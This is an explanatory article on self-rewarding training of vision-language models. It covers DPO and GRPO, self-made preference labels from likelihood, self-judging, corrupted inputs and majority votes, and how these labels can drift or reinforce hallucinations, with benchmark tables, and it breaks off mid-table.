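# Self-rewarding training of vision-language models: visual constraints and the drift of self-made preference labels

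## What self-rewarding training of a vision-language model is

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. After the first stages of training, developers usually improve such a model by showing it which of two answers to a question is better. People or a stronger model normally make that judgement, but in self-rewarding training the model makes it instead. The model writes several answers about an image, scores them and learns from the scores, and the updated model then starts the next round. This is attractive because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. However, the scores are pseudo-labels, which means that the model produced them and training treats them as correct, though nothing in the procedure guarantees that they are.

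### How these models work and why they hallucinate

Most vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder that turns the picture into numerical vectors, a connector that maps those vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model itself, which writes an answer from the mapped image and the question. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text, separately. They then align the two using captioned images, and finish with instruction tuning, in which the model practises answering questions about images. The language model has therefore learned many associations from text before it receives any images.

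Those associations make up the language prior, which is what the model would predict from text alone. The prior helps when it matches the image, as it usually does. When it doesn't match, the model often follows the prior anyway and produces a hallucination, a statement that the image contradicts or does not support.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, created such disagreements by changing one countable detail of a familiar thing. For instance, they added a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo and asked how many stripes it had. All five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, mean accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of all answers were the number that common knowledge would suggest, so the errors were not random miscounts. Writing the subject's name into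 the picture lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, while masking the background raised it by about 21. The models plausibly recognised the brand from the image and then took the count from memory.

Somewhat newer models show the same weakness. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored 78.3% on ordinary images and 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. The prompts deliberately reminded the models of the usual fact before asking, so this was a stress test, not an estimate of everyday error. An example in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) shows the effect of wording alone. A Qwen2.5 model had to supply the last word of a caption about a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman holds "up to her" something. When the researchers changed the phrase to "in front of her" and kept the same image, the prior probability of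 "nose" dropped from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model's answer switched from "nose" to "face".

Instruction tuning also makes models prone to hallucinating objects that are common in the tuning data. Li and colleagues analysed four models and found that roughly half of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most frequent objects in MSCOCO, the annotated photo collection used to build much of that data.

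*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, one of two hallucination measures that recur in this literature. CHAIR compares the objects mentioned in a caption with the objects in the image, for 80 MSCOCO object types. CHAIR-i is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and CHAIR-s is the share of captions (or sentences) with at least one such object. Lower is better for both. The scores are sensitive to the wording of the instruction. For some models, they doubled when Li and colleagues replaced one instruction with a near-synonym that produced longer captions.

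POPE, an alternative proposed by the same team, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are not. The absent objects are either drawn at random, taken from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or taken from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The last setting tests most directly whether the model answers from association.

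### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). The older way to use such pairs was to train a separate reward model on them and then run reinforcement learning against that reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can replace both stages:

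$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (for a vision-language model, the image and the question), $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is their number, so the loss is an average over all pairs. The quantity $h(y)$ measures how much more probable training has made answer $y$. The model in training gives answer $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding probability under a fixed reference copy, normally the model before this stage. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

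The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. For the reinforcement-learning objective with a penalty on distance from the reference, the best policy satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that takes a lot of computation to evaluate. Because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the difference between the two answers' rewards, leaving the expression inside $\sigma$ above.

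At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so $h$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the argument of $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (0.693 + 0.693) \approx 0.139$, and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with the largest weight on pairs that the model currently orders the other way round. This weighting makes sense when the labels are right, but the loss cannot detect a wrong label, so a mislabelled pair that the model had ordered correctly pushes it especially hard in the wrong direction.

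### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from the DeepSeekMath project of 2024, works with numerical rewards instead of pairs. The model samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the method turns rewards into advantages by comparing each answer with its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r + \delta}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $s_r$ is their standard deviation. The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from a reference model.

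If four answers have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the centred rewards are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Dividing these by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 (ignoring $\delta$). *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends on how the standard deviation is computed; using $G-1$ instead of $G$ as its divisor would give ±0.87 here. In *Vision-SR1*, a method for vision-language models, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) first present the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation, which leaves ±0.5, and then with that division.

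*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is small. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the single success gets +1.73, whereas with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, each success gets +1. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. This matters for self-made rewards because an answer that the model wrongly scores as the only good one in its group is reinforced more strongly than if it were one of two scored as good.

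### Where the loop comes from

Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University proposed the loop, for text only, in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024). Standard practice was to train a reward model on human preferences and then freeze it. The team argued that a frozen reward model limits how much the trained model can improve, and that a single model could both answer instructions and judge the answers, getting better at both. They started from Llama 2 70B and two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. The first set held 3,200 highly ranked instructions with answers. The second held 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer; a model wrote these evaluations, and the team kept those whose scores agreed with human rankings. After supervised training on both sets, the team ran the loop as follows.

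1. Generate new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. Sample four answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have the same model score each answer from 0 to 5 against a written rubric, three times over, and average the scores.
4. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the prompt if the two scores are equal.
5. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, then go back to step 1 with the result.

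The first of the three reported iterations is only supervised training on seed data. The second trained the model on 3,964 self-made pairs, and the third on 6,942. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% after the first iteration to 15.38% after the second and 20.44% after the third. The final score placed the model above Claude 2 and Gemini Pro on the leaderboard at the time.

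Some of that gain may come from longer answers. The average answer more than doubled in length between the first and third iterations, and Yuan and colleagues note that length is known to correlate with estimated quality. But they also preferred the later iterations in a blind comparison on 50 instructions. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and the team called the results preliminary because it had run only three iterations in one setting.

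### What changes when the prompt contains an image

All five steps also apply to a vision-language model, with an image and a question in place of the text prompt. Step 3 differs because the model has to process the image again to score an answer, using the same encoder, connector and language prior that shaped the answer.

Suppose the model samples four answers about the four-stripe shoe, and three of them give the count as three stripes while one gives it as four. If the prior that shaped the answers also shapes the model's scores, "three stripes" scores highest, the correct answer is rejected, and DPO makes the error more likely in the next round. Because the same weights produce and judge the answers, the judge is least reliable on the images where the answers are least reliable. A separate judge would also make mistakes, but on different images, so it would reject some of the model's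 errors.

In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) make this argument and conclude that the reward needs a visual constraint, a term or test that depends on whether the answer fits the image. In their own experiments, the risk did not always materialise. As a baseline, they applied the recipe of Yuan and colleagues directly to LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, object hallucination appeared to fall, with CHAIR-s dropping from 48.8 to 24.0 and POPE rising slightly from 85.90 to 86.88. CHAIR also changes with caption length, so the drop in CHAIR-s calls for some caution. The score on LLaVA-W, a broader benchmark, fell from 63.4 to 61.2 in that version and from 70.7 to 65.6 in the 13-billion version.

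### Label drift

Label drift occurs when the model's own labels agree less often with an outside judgement of quality over successive training rounds. This judgement comes from an oracle, which may be people, known answers or a stronger model. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure this agreement on the model's current answers and call it self-reward fidelity.

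Drift is a change in label accuracy across rounds, so labels can be inaccurate without drifting. Labels that are right 70% of the time in every round are poor but do not drift, while labels that fall from 95% to 80% accuracy are drifting even though they are still more accurate. Both kinds of error mislead training, but when labels drift, each round also trains on worse labels than the one before.

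Drift is not inevitable. In the original text experiment, the model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% after the first iteration to 81.7% after the third. However, those rankings covered human-written answers from the seed collection, so the figures don't measure how well each model ranked its own answers, which are what the loop trains on. Zhu and colleagues describe later results as mixed, with the same recipe improving some models and causing others to collapse.

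### What "self-rewarding" leaves out

The name usually promises that no person labelled preferences during the loop. It does not promise that no outside information came in, and a gain may owe as much to that information as to the model's own verdicts. A method may keep any of these:

- Human-made seed data, such as the ranked Open Assistant answers that taught the first self-rewarding model how to judge.
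- Other models in supporting roles. Yuan and colleagues used a fixed Llama 2 chat model to write new prompts, and Claude 2 to decide which saved version of the model to keep.
- A pretrained similarity model. Zhou and colleagues score how well each sentence matches the image with CLIP, a separate model that places images and texts in a common space.
- Known answers. In Vision-SR1 the model earns a "self-reward" for a description of the image if it can answer the question from that description alone, and checking this takes the correct answer.
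- A program that computes all or part of the reward, for example by testing whether the output follows a required format.
- Images and questions that people selected. Zhou and colleagues drew about 13,000 from an existing instruction dataset, and the Vision-SR1 team drew about 47,000 from 24 public benchmarks.

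## How a model scores its own answers

A self-rewarding loop has to rank the model's own answers. It can compare the probabilities the model gave them, ask the model which is better, or corrupt the input used to generate one answer so that that answer is probably worse. All three methods avoid the need for people to label preferences, but they fail on different images and still rely on different kinds of outside help.

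### Likelihood

While a vision-language model writes, it computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one), given the image, the question and the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole sentence. Zhou and colleagues use it as the language part of a reward that also includes image similarity:

$$R_T(s) = \prod_{o=1}^{N} P(r_o \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{o-1})$$

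Here $s$ is a sentence of $N$ tokens, $r_o$ is its $o$-th token, and $x$ is the image together with the question. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed every factor.

The model's score measures how expected a sentence is, and a false sentence can be more expected than a true one. Suppose an image shows a shoe with four stripes. After "The shoe has", the model gives probability 0.70 to "three" and 0.20 to "four", and then 0.95 to "stripes" in either case. The false ending scores 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 and the true one 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, so the false sentence becomes the chosen answer. Without the image, "four" might have had a probability near zero, but the image's effect is too small here to overcome the language prior.

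Multiplying token probabilities also penalises length. A sentence of 5 tokens with probability 0.85 each scores 0.44, while a sentence of 20 tokens with probability 0.95 each scores only 0.36, even though the model gave every token in it a higher probability. Taking the geometric mean per token removes this penalty, so the short sentence scores 0.85 and the long one 0.95. However, the mean rewards padding. The ending "four stripes" has a geometric mean of 0.44, and three more words with probability 0.99 each would raise it to 0.71 without adding anything about the shoe. The mean also still gives the true count the lower score, because the two endings are equally long. Zhou and colleagues use the plain product within a sentence but add up the sentence scores across an answer, which penalises long sentences and means that extra sentences can only raise the answer's score.

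With likelihood as the only reward, the average benchmark score rose from 66.61 to 68.46 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, but only from 68.08 to 68.12 for the 13-billion version. Training on labels based on likelihood makes probable answers more probable, which helps only where the model's most probable answer is right more often than a typical sample. Majority voting, which treats the most frequent answer as correct, depends on much the same condition.

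### Prompted judgement

The model can also compare its own answers and choose the better one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this approach with LLaVA-1.5 in a method called SIMA, described in *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*. The model wrote two answers to each of 17,000 prompts from its own instruction-tuning data, one by always taking the most probable next token and one by random sampling. It then received both answers with a prompt to judge how accurately they described the objects, their relationships and their attributes, along with two worked examples of the expected format. The model wrote a short comparison and the number of the better answer, and the team trained it on the resulting pairs with DPO.

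SIMA's judging prompt includes the reference answer from the instruction data, and LLaVA's developers had used GPT-4 to create such data. Wang and colleagues still present SIMA as free of external models and data, and argue that including the answers is reasonable because the model had already trained on them. But with the reference answer in the prompt, the judge's task is largely to compare two texts with a third, which it can do without relying much on the image.

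The judge can make mistakes even when it compares answers with a reference. In one example from the paper, the image shows a market and the reference mentions a man wearing a backpack. The judge picks the answer the researchers consider correct, but it criticises the other for mentioning a backpack, which it wrongly states is missing from the reference. The answer it picks also mentions a backpack. With the three criteria removed, the judge makes the same false claim and picks the answer the researchers consider worse.

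The researchers judged 500 pairs themselves to check the verdicts. SIMA's choices agreed with theirs on 89.8% of pairs with the criteria and 78.2% without them. GPT-4V, given the same judging prompt, agreed on 95.6%. SIMA had the reference when ranking the answers, so its figures overstate how well it could rank them from the image alone.

Training with the criteria lowered CHAIR-s for the 7-billion-parameter model from 50.8 to 40.9 and raised its LLaVA-W score from 63.4 to 66.1. Without the criteria, CHAIR-s still fell to 41.5, but LLaVA-W barely changed, at 63.3. On Mementos, which tests for hallucinated objects in sequences of images, the score rose from 39.29% to 46.08% with the criteria and only to 41.55% without them. Using the reference itself as the chosen answer and the model's answer as the rejected one lowered CHAIR-s only to 47.3. Reference answers thus helped more for ranking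 the model's own answers than as text to imitate. Over repeated rounds of training on the 13-billion-parameter model, most of the gain came in the first round, and the average levelled off by the third.

The nearest evidence on judgement without a reference answer comes from a baseline in which Zhou and colleagues applied the text-only recipe of Yuan and colleagues to LLaVA-1.5. Besides the fall in hallucination and the loss on LLaVA-W, the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 71.6 to 74.3 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and fell from 67.7 to 64.5 on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test. The recipe changed the model considerably, improving some results and worsening others.

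### Pairs made by damaging the input

Some methods label preferences without inspecting the answers. They have the model answer once under good conditions and once under bad ones, and label the first answer as better.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*, call their version STIC. They took 6,000 unlabelled photographs from MSCOCO. The model wrote the chosen description of each from the clear image, using a prompt that led it through the image step by step. For the rejected description, they gave the model, at random, either a copy with low resolution or distorted colours, or the clear image with a prompt asking for objects that might plausibly be there. They then trained the model with DPO plus a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen description. GPT-4 drafted the prompts, and people selected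 the good ones.

LLaVA-1.6's average over seven benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 58.7, but the preference pairs account for only part of this gain. A second stage fine-tuned the model on 5,000 labelled examples from its earlier training, with its own image descriptions added to the questions. The model also described each image before answering at test time, and without this step the average was 57.6. The rejected descriptions contributed to the gain, since training on the chosen ones alone gave 71.8 on ScienceQA, compared with 75.3 for the full method and 68.9 for the original model.

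*Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the question fixed and changes only the image. Its method, SeVa, has LLaVA-1.5 answer once from the original picture and once from a copy with added noise. It discards cases where the two answers are identical, which left about 8,000 of 16,000 image-question pairs. On MM-Vet, a test of combined skills scored by GPT-4, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 30.5 to 37.2 and the 13-billion-parameter model from 35.4 to 41.0. Further supervised training on 132,000 labelled examples instead brought the smaller model only to 33.9.

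Scores changed much less on tests that leave less room for a judge's taste. POPE rose from 85.9 to 86.7 for the smaller model, and accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, fell from 62.0 to 60.7. The largest gains were on the two benchmarks that GPT-4 scored, where answers also became longer. Some of the improvement may therefore be in style and detail rather than in perception.

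Zhu, Zhao and colleagues obtained 37.2 on MM-Vet with moderate noise in the picture and 34.6 with strong noise, and they argue that the most useful rejected answers are wrong but plausible. Mirroring the picture gave 33.7, which is harder to explain by label quality. Mirroring makes text hard to read and swaps left with right, but it leaves most objects as recognisable as before, so many of the rejected answers were probably no worse than the chosen ones.

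Deng and colleagues state that they assume a better prompt yields a better description with high probability. One of their examples shows how the label can penalise a reasonable answer. Given a blurred photograph of a skier, the model wrote that the person was "likely skiing or snowboarding". The hedge was appropriate given how blurred the image was, but training treats it as the worse answer.

Damaging the image also changes the model's answer least where the language prior is strongest. The model may count three stripes on the four-stripe shoe in both the clear and the noisy picture. If the two answers are identical, SeVa discards the pair. If the wording differs, SeVa keeps the pair, but both answers contain the same error, so training on them cannot correct the count. The approach works on details that the model describes correctly from a clear image but not from a damaged one.

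The two answers may also differ in ways unrelated to accuracy, especially in STIC, where the chosen and rejected descriptions answer different prompts. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, show that a reward trained on pairs learns every consistent difference between the two sides, including length and style. They therefore damage the answer instead of the image. For example, they change "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence", which alters one fact but keeps the length and style the same.

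A gain after training does not necessarily mean the preference labels were accurate. The same team gave a model one round of DPO on pairs of its own captions. Its CHAIR-s score (lower is better) fell from 44.6 to 41.4 when a program had checked which caption was better, and to 41.2 when the pairs were random.

### When a self-made label carries information

All of these labels can teach the model something only if following them selects better answers than the model gives on average. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, make this precise for text-only models. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from model $f$, and let $f[w]$ be the same model after reweighting its answers by its own verdicts, for instance by keeping only those it accepts. The generation-verification gap is

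$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f[w]) - J(f)$$

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and, as a judge, accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Accepted right answers then make up 48% of all its answers, and accepted wrong ones make up 16%. This means 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 15 points over the original 60%. If the judge also accepted 80% of the wrong answers, only 60% of the accepted answers would be right, and the gap would be zero.

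To be useful for training, a model's verdicts must distinguish good answers from bad ones to the same question. For preference pairs, this means that the label must pick the better answer more often than the worse one. The verdicts don't have to be correct more often than the answers, although people often summarise the condition that way. For example, if a model answers 90% of questions correctly and accepts 90% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, its verdicts are correct only 86% of the time, yet 94% of the accepted answers are right. A judge that accepted everything would be correct 90% of the time but would filter out no wrong answers.

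Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question. On grade-school mathematics, the gap was positive for medium and large models and roughly zero or negative for the smallest. On factual questions, the Qwen-2 models answered up to 41% correctly, but the gap stayed below one point at every size. A model that doesn't know a fact can't use it to check its own answer. Small sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, produced a large gap only in the largest models. When the team repeated the training on mathematics, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied.

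These experiments involved no images, so applying their results to vision takes some inference. A detail that the image encoder missed is like a fact the model doesn't know, because processing the image again with the same encoder recovers little. Checking whether a named object is present may be easier than writing a full description, so the gap between checking and generating could be larger there. Creating preference pairs by damaging the input image avoids the need to judge answers, but it still requires the answer from the clear image to be better on average.

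### How accurately vision-language models judge

Li, Fan and colleagues tested how often scoring answers by likelihood agrees with human preferences on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers about images. Random guessing would agree half the time. They compared likelihood with a small linear scorer applied to the frozen model's internal state at an intermediate layer. They trained the scorer to distinguish human-written web captions from damaged copies, and chose the layer using a different, labelled benchmark.

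| Model | Likelihood, % agreement | Linear scorer, % agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 56.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 52.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54.2 | 68.2 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 57.0 | 60.2 |

Likelihood did only slightly better than guessing, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The scorer's results suggest that the models contain more information about which answer fits the image than is reflected in their likelihoods, although the captions added some outside knowledge. Choosing by likelihood still beat majority voting by 9.2 points on hard questions where the most frequent answer was wrong 32% of the time.

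Asking the model to judge in words works better than the linear scorer, but it is far from reliable. On MMRB2, a benchmark that also includes generated and edited images, Qwen3-VL 32B agreed with people on 64.6% of comparisons when asked in words, while the linear scorer on the same model reached 59.9%. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, have published scores of 65.8% and 67.2%.

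Judges can also respond to features unrelated to the image, of which answer length is the best documented. On the safety and bias questions of another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, the linear scorer for the 2-billion-parameter model was right 99.8% of the time, while the one for the 8-billion-parameter model was right 18.7% of the time, despite the same training recipe. The team traced this to length, which correlated positively with the score for one model size and negatively for the other. A length bias can therefore favour short answers, and it may reverse when developers switch to a larger model.

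Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Li, Fan and colleagues guarded against it by presenting each pair of answers to Qwen3-VL 32B in both orders. Among the text-only models of Song and colleagues, the average probability of preferring the first answer was 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the bias was mild on average but varied. In SIMA, the researchers preferred the second answer in 317 of 500 pairs, while the vision-language model chose it 285 times with the criteria and 254 times without them. A bias towards the first answer could explain the model's lower counts, but so could random errors, which would also pull the counts towards an even split.

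Self-preference is the tendency to rate one's own output too highly. Its effect is less obvious when every candidate answer comes from the same model. Song and colleagues found that their text models most often gave their own answers 10 out of 10. Equal leniency towards all answers does not change their ranking, but it creates ties, and the recipe of Yuan and colleagues discards tied prompts. Favouring the answers most familiar to the model would do more damage, because the model's scores would then repeat the likelihood score, including its faults.

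Benchmark accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well a judge will perform in a self-rewarding loop, because the benchmarks mostly contain other models' answers. Li, Fan and colleagues retrained their scorer on a model's own outputs, which programs had sorted into right and wrong. The scorer's agreement with people on VL-RewardBench fell to 61.5%. But when it picked one caption out of 16, the share of captions naming absent objects (CHAIR-s) was 5.1 points lower than for the model's default captions. The scorers trained on damaged captions brought no improvement. CHAIR had also supplied the caption labels for the retraining, so the result doesn't show that the captions were more accurate in other ways.

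## Majority votes as labels, on given and self-written questions

Many questions about images have a short final answer, such as a number, a word or one of several listed options. A model can label these questions by majority voting, in which it answers each question several times and training treats the most common answer as correct. This requires no scoring, judging prompt or reference answer, but the winning answer is still a pseudo-label, since only the model's own samples support it.

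### Voting as a reward

The model samples $n$ answers to one question about an image, and a simple program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each. Each sample then receives the reward

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } a^* \text{ is the commonest of } a_1, \dots, a_n$$

With these rewards, GRPO makes the winning answer more likely and all others less likely.

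Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Among nine samples, the majority is right if at least five samples are right, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{9-k} \approx 0.73$$

If each sample has a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives the majority vote about a 27% chance. Voting therefore strengthens whichever answer already leads, and the effect compounds over rounds of training. If training raised the model's chance of a right answer from 60% to 73%, the next vote of nine would be right about 94% of the time, compared with only about 6% if training lowered that chance from 40% to 27%.

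With more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote with less than half of the samples. For example, it usually wins if it has a 40% chance of appearing in each sample and six wrong answers have a 10% chance each. However, this helps only when errors are spread across several answers, and errors from the language prior tend to concentrate on one, as they did on the altered images of Vo and colleagues.

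In the four-stripe shoe example, if seven of nine samples count three stripes and two count four, the advantages are +0.53 for each wrong answer and −1.87 for each right one. Training then strongly discourages the right answer. If all nine samples count three, every advantage is zero, so voting neither corrects nor strengthens the error.

### Voting on questions that people wrote

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, used this reward in their MM-UPT method. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, on its own votes, using images and questions from three collections of visual mathematics problems (Geometry3K, GeoQA and MMR1) with the answers withheld. The outside inputs were the questions, which people had written and selected, and the program that extracts the final answers.

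The table gives the average accuracy over four benchmarks of visual mathematics. The untrained model scored 49.47.

| Training questions | GRPO with known answers | GRPO with votes | Fine-tuning on answers that won the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 53.22 | 51.23 | 49.75 |
| GeoQA | 51.65 | 51.97 | 49.78 |
| MMR1 | 53.17 | 53.17 | 49.97 |

On two of the three collections, training on majority votes did as well as training on the known answers. The largest gains came from MMR1, where accuracy rose from 66.3% to 72.9% on MathVista and from 62.9% to 68.7% on We-Math. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers chosen by vote barely helped (last column), so the labels alone don't explain the gain. Unlike fine-tuning, GRPO also lowers the probability of the losing answers and repeats the vote as the model changes.

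Wei and colleagues compared voting with two methods from the previous section. Yuan and colleagues' method, in which the model grades its own answers in words, scored between 50.27 and 51.18. STIC, which creates preference pairs by damaging the input, scored slightly below the untrained model on all three collections. STIC trains a model to describe images, so a test on mathematics problems may not suit it.

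Wei and colleagues also tested the case in which a wrong answer usually gets the most votes. They used ThinkLite-11K, which keeps only questions the model rarely answers correctly. Training on majority votes for these questions lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, and the average fell from 49.47 to 44.11. They therefore recommend training on labelled data first and then using votes to refine the model.

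That advice is hard to apply without labels, because the signals available during training look much the same in both cases. On MMR1, the share of samples that agreed with the vote rose steadily and the answers became less varied, but a model settling on wrong answers would produce the same curves. Telling the two cases apart requires known answers to at least some of the questions.

### Where voting lowers accuracy

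Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, applied voting to a wider range of models and compared it with a method of their own, described below. These are their accuracies on MathVision, a benchmark of competition-style problems with images:

| Model | Untrained | Voting | Soft agreement with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 12.8 | 9.6 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.5 | 21.3 | 24.8 |
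| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.0 | 27.5 | 30.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 20.8 | 22.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 47.8 | 48.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 38.6 | 40.2 | 43.4 |

The fall for the 2-billion-parameter model fits the arithmetic above, since the most common answer from a model this weak is probably often wrong. The fall for Qwen3-VL-8B, the most accurate model in the table before training, needs another explanation. Its drop from 53.0 to 51.7 could be chance, since it amounts to only about four of the test's 304 problems. But it also fell from 48.2 to 46.8 on DynaMath, which has 5,010 questions generated from 501 originals, and GLM-4.1V-9B fell from 38.6 to 37.2 on the same test.

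One possible reason is that a strong model answers most of its training questions unanimously, and those questions contribute no reward signal. Its votes split on the questions that are hardest for it, where the most common answer is least reliable. High label accuracy across all the questions would then be a poor guide to label accuracy on the ones that drive the training.

Training on votes also compared less favorably with training on known answers than in the earlier study. Across five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 34.6 before training, between 35.4 and 36.1 after training on votes, and between 37.5 and 37.7 after GRPO with known answers. Training on votes therefore produced between a quarter and a half of the gain from known answers.

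Wu and colleagues link these weaknesses to a loss of variety. During training on MMR1, voting sharply reduced the entropy of the model's output, meaning that the model concentrated its probability on fewer continuations, and its answers became much shorter. On MathVision, pass@10, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in ten attempts, fell from 0.66 to 0.58 after training on votes, even though accuracy on a single attempt rose. Training on known answers lowered pass@10 only to 0.63. Voting thus made the model more consistent, but the model lost some correct solutions that it had previously found occasionally.

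Accuracy also fell on some tasks outside mathematics. After training on majority votes on GeoQA's geometry problems, accuracy on ChartQA, which tests chart reading, fell from 85.7% to 82.6%. After training on MMR1, accuracy on MMVP, a test of visual detail, fell from 77.2% to 74.6%.

### Soft agreement and a frozen judge

Wu and colleagues replace the majority vote with a softer reward and add a judge. Each sample's starting reward is the share of all samples that give the same answer. If eight samples split 4, 3 and 1 among three answers, voting gives those answers rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the softer reward gives 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The second answer, which may be the right one, therefore gets three quarters of the first answer's reward instead of nothing.

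Agreement still says nothing about quality, so a frozen judge adjusts it. This judge is a copy of the starting model whose weights stay fixed throughout training. It receives the image, the question and one full response, and gives an overall score $s$ between 0 and 1. The prompt assigns half of the score to the correctness of the answer, 30% to the reasoning and 20% to the use of the image. The method multiplies the agreement reward by

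$$g(s) = 1 + 0.2\,\sigma(s - 0.95) - 0.2\,\sigma(0.40 - s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A response that breaks the required format also loses 0.5. The team bounded the adjustment so that a mistaken judge can't dominate training.

The formula adjusts the reward much less than one might expect from the two factors of 0.2. A perfect score multiplies the reward by about 1.03, and a score of zero multiplies it by about 0.94. In the 4–3–1 example, the second answer would need a multiplier a third larger than the first answer's to overtake it. With these settings and eight samples, the judge can break ties and rank different lines of reasoning that reach the same answer, but it can't lift a minority answer above the leading one.

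The last component replaces GRPO's usual normalisation. With $R_k$ as the adjusted reward of response $k$, the advantage becomes

$$A_k = R_k - \log \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{R_j}$$

Wu and colleagues show that this equals the logarithm of a probability proportional to $e^{R_k}$, and they interpret training as moving the model towards that distribution. In the 4–3–1 example, leaving the judge aside, the target gives the leading answer 54.5% of the probability, up from 50% of the samples, the second answer 36.1% and the third 9.4%. A majority vote would aim to give the leading answer 100%. Soft agreement also strengthens the leading answer, but more slowly, which leaves more room for later corrections.

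The ablation, in which the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with parts of the method left out, gave these accuracies:

| Reward | MathVision | DynaMath |
|---|---|---|
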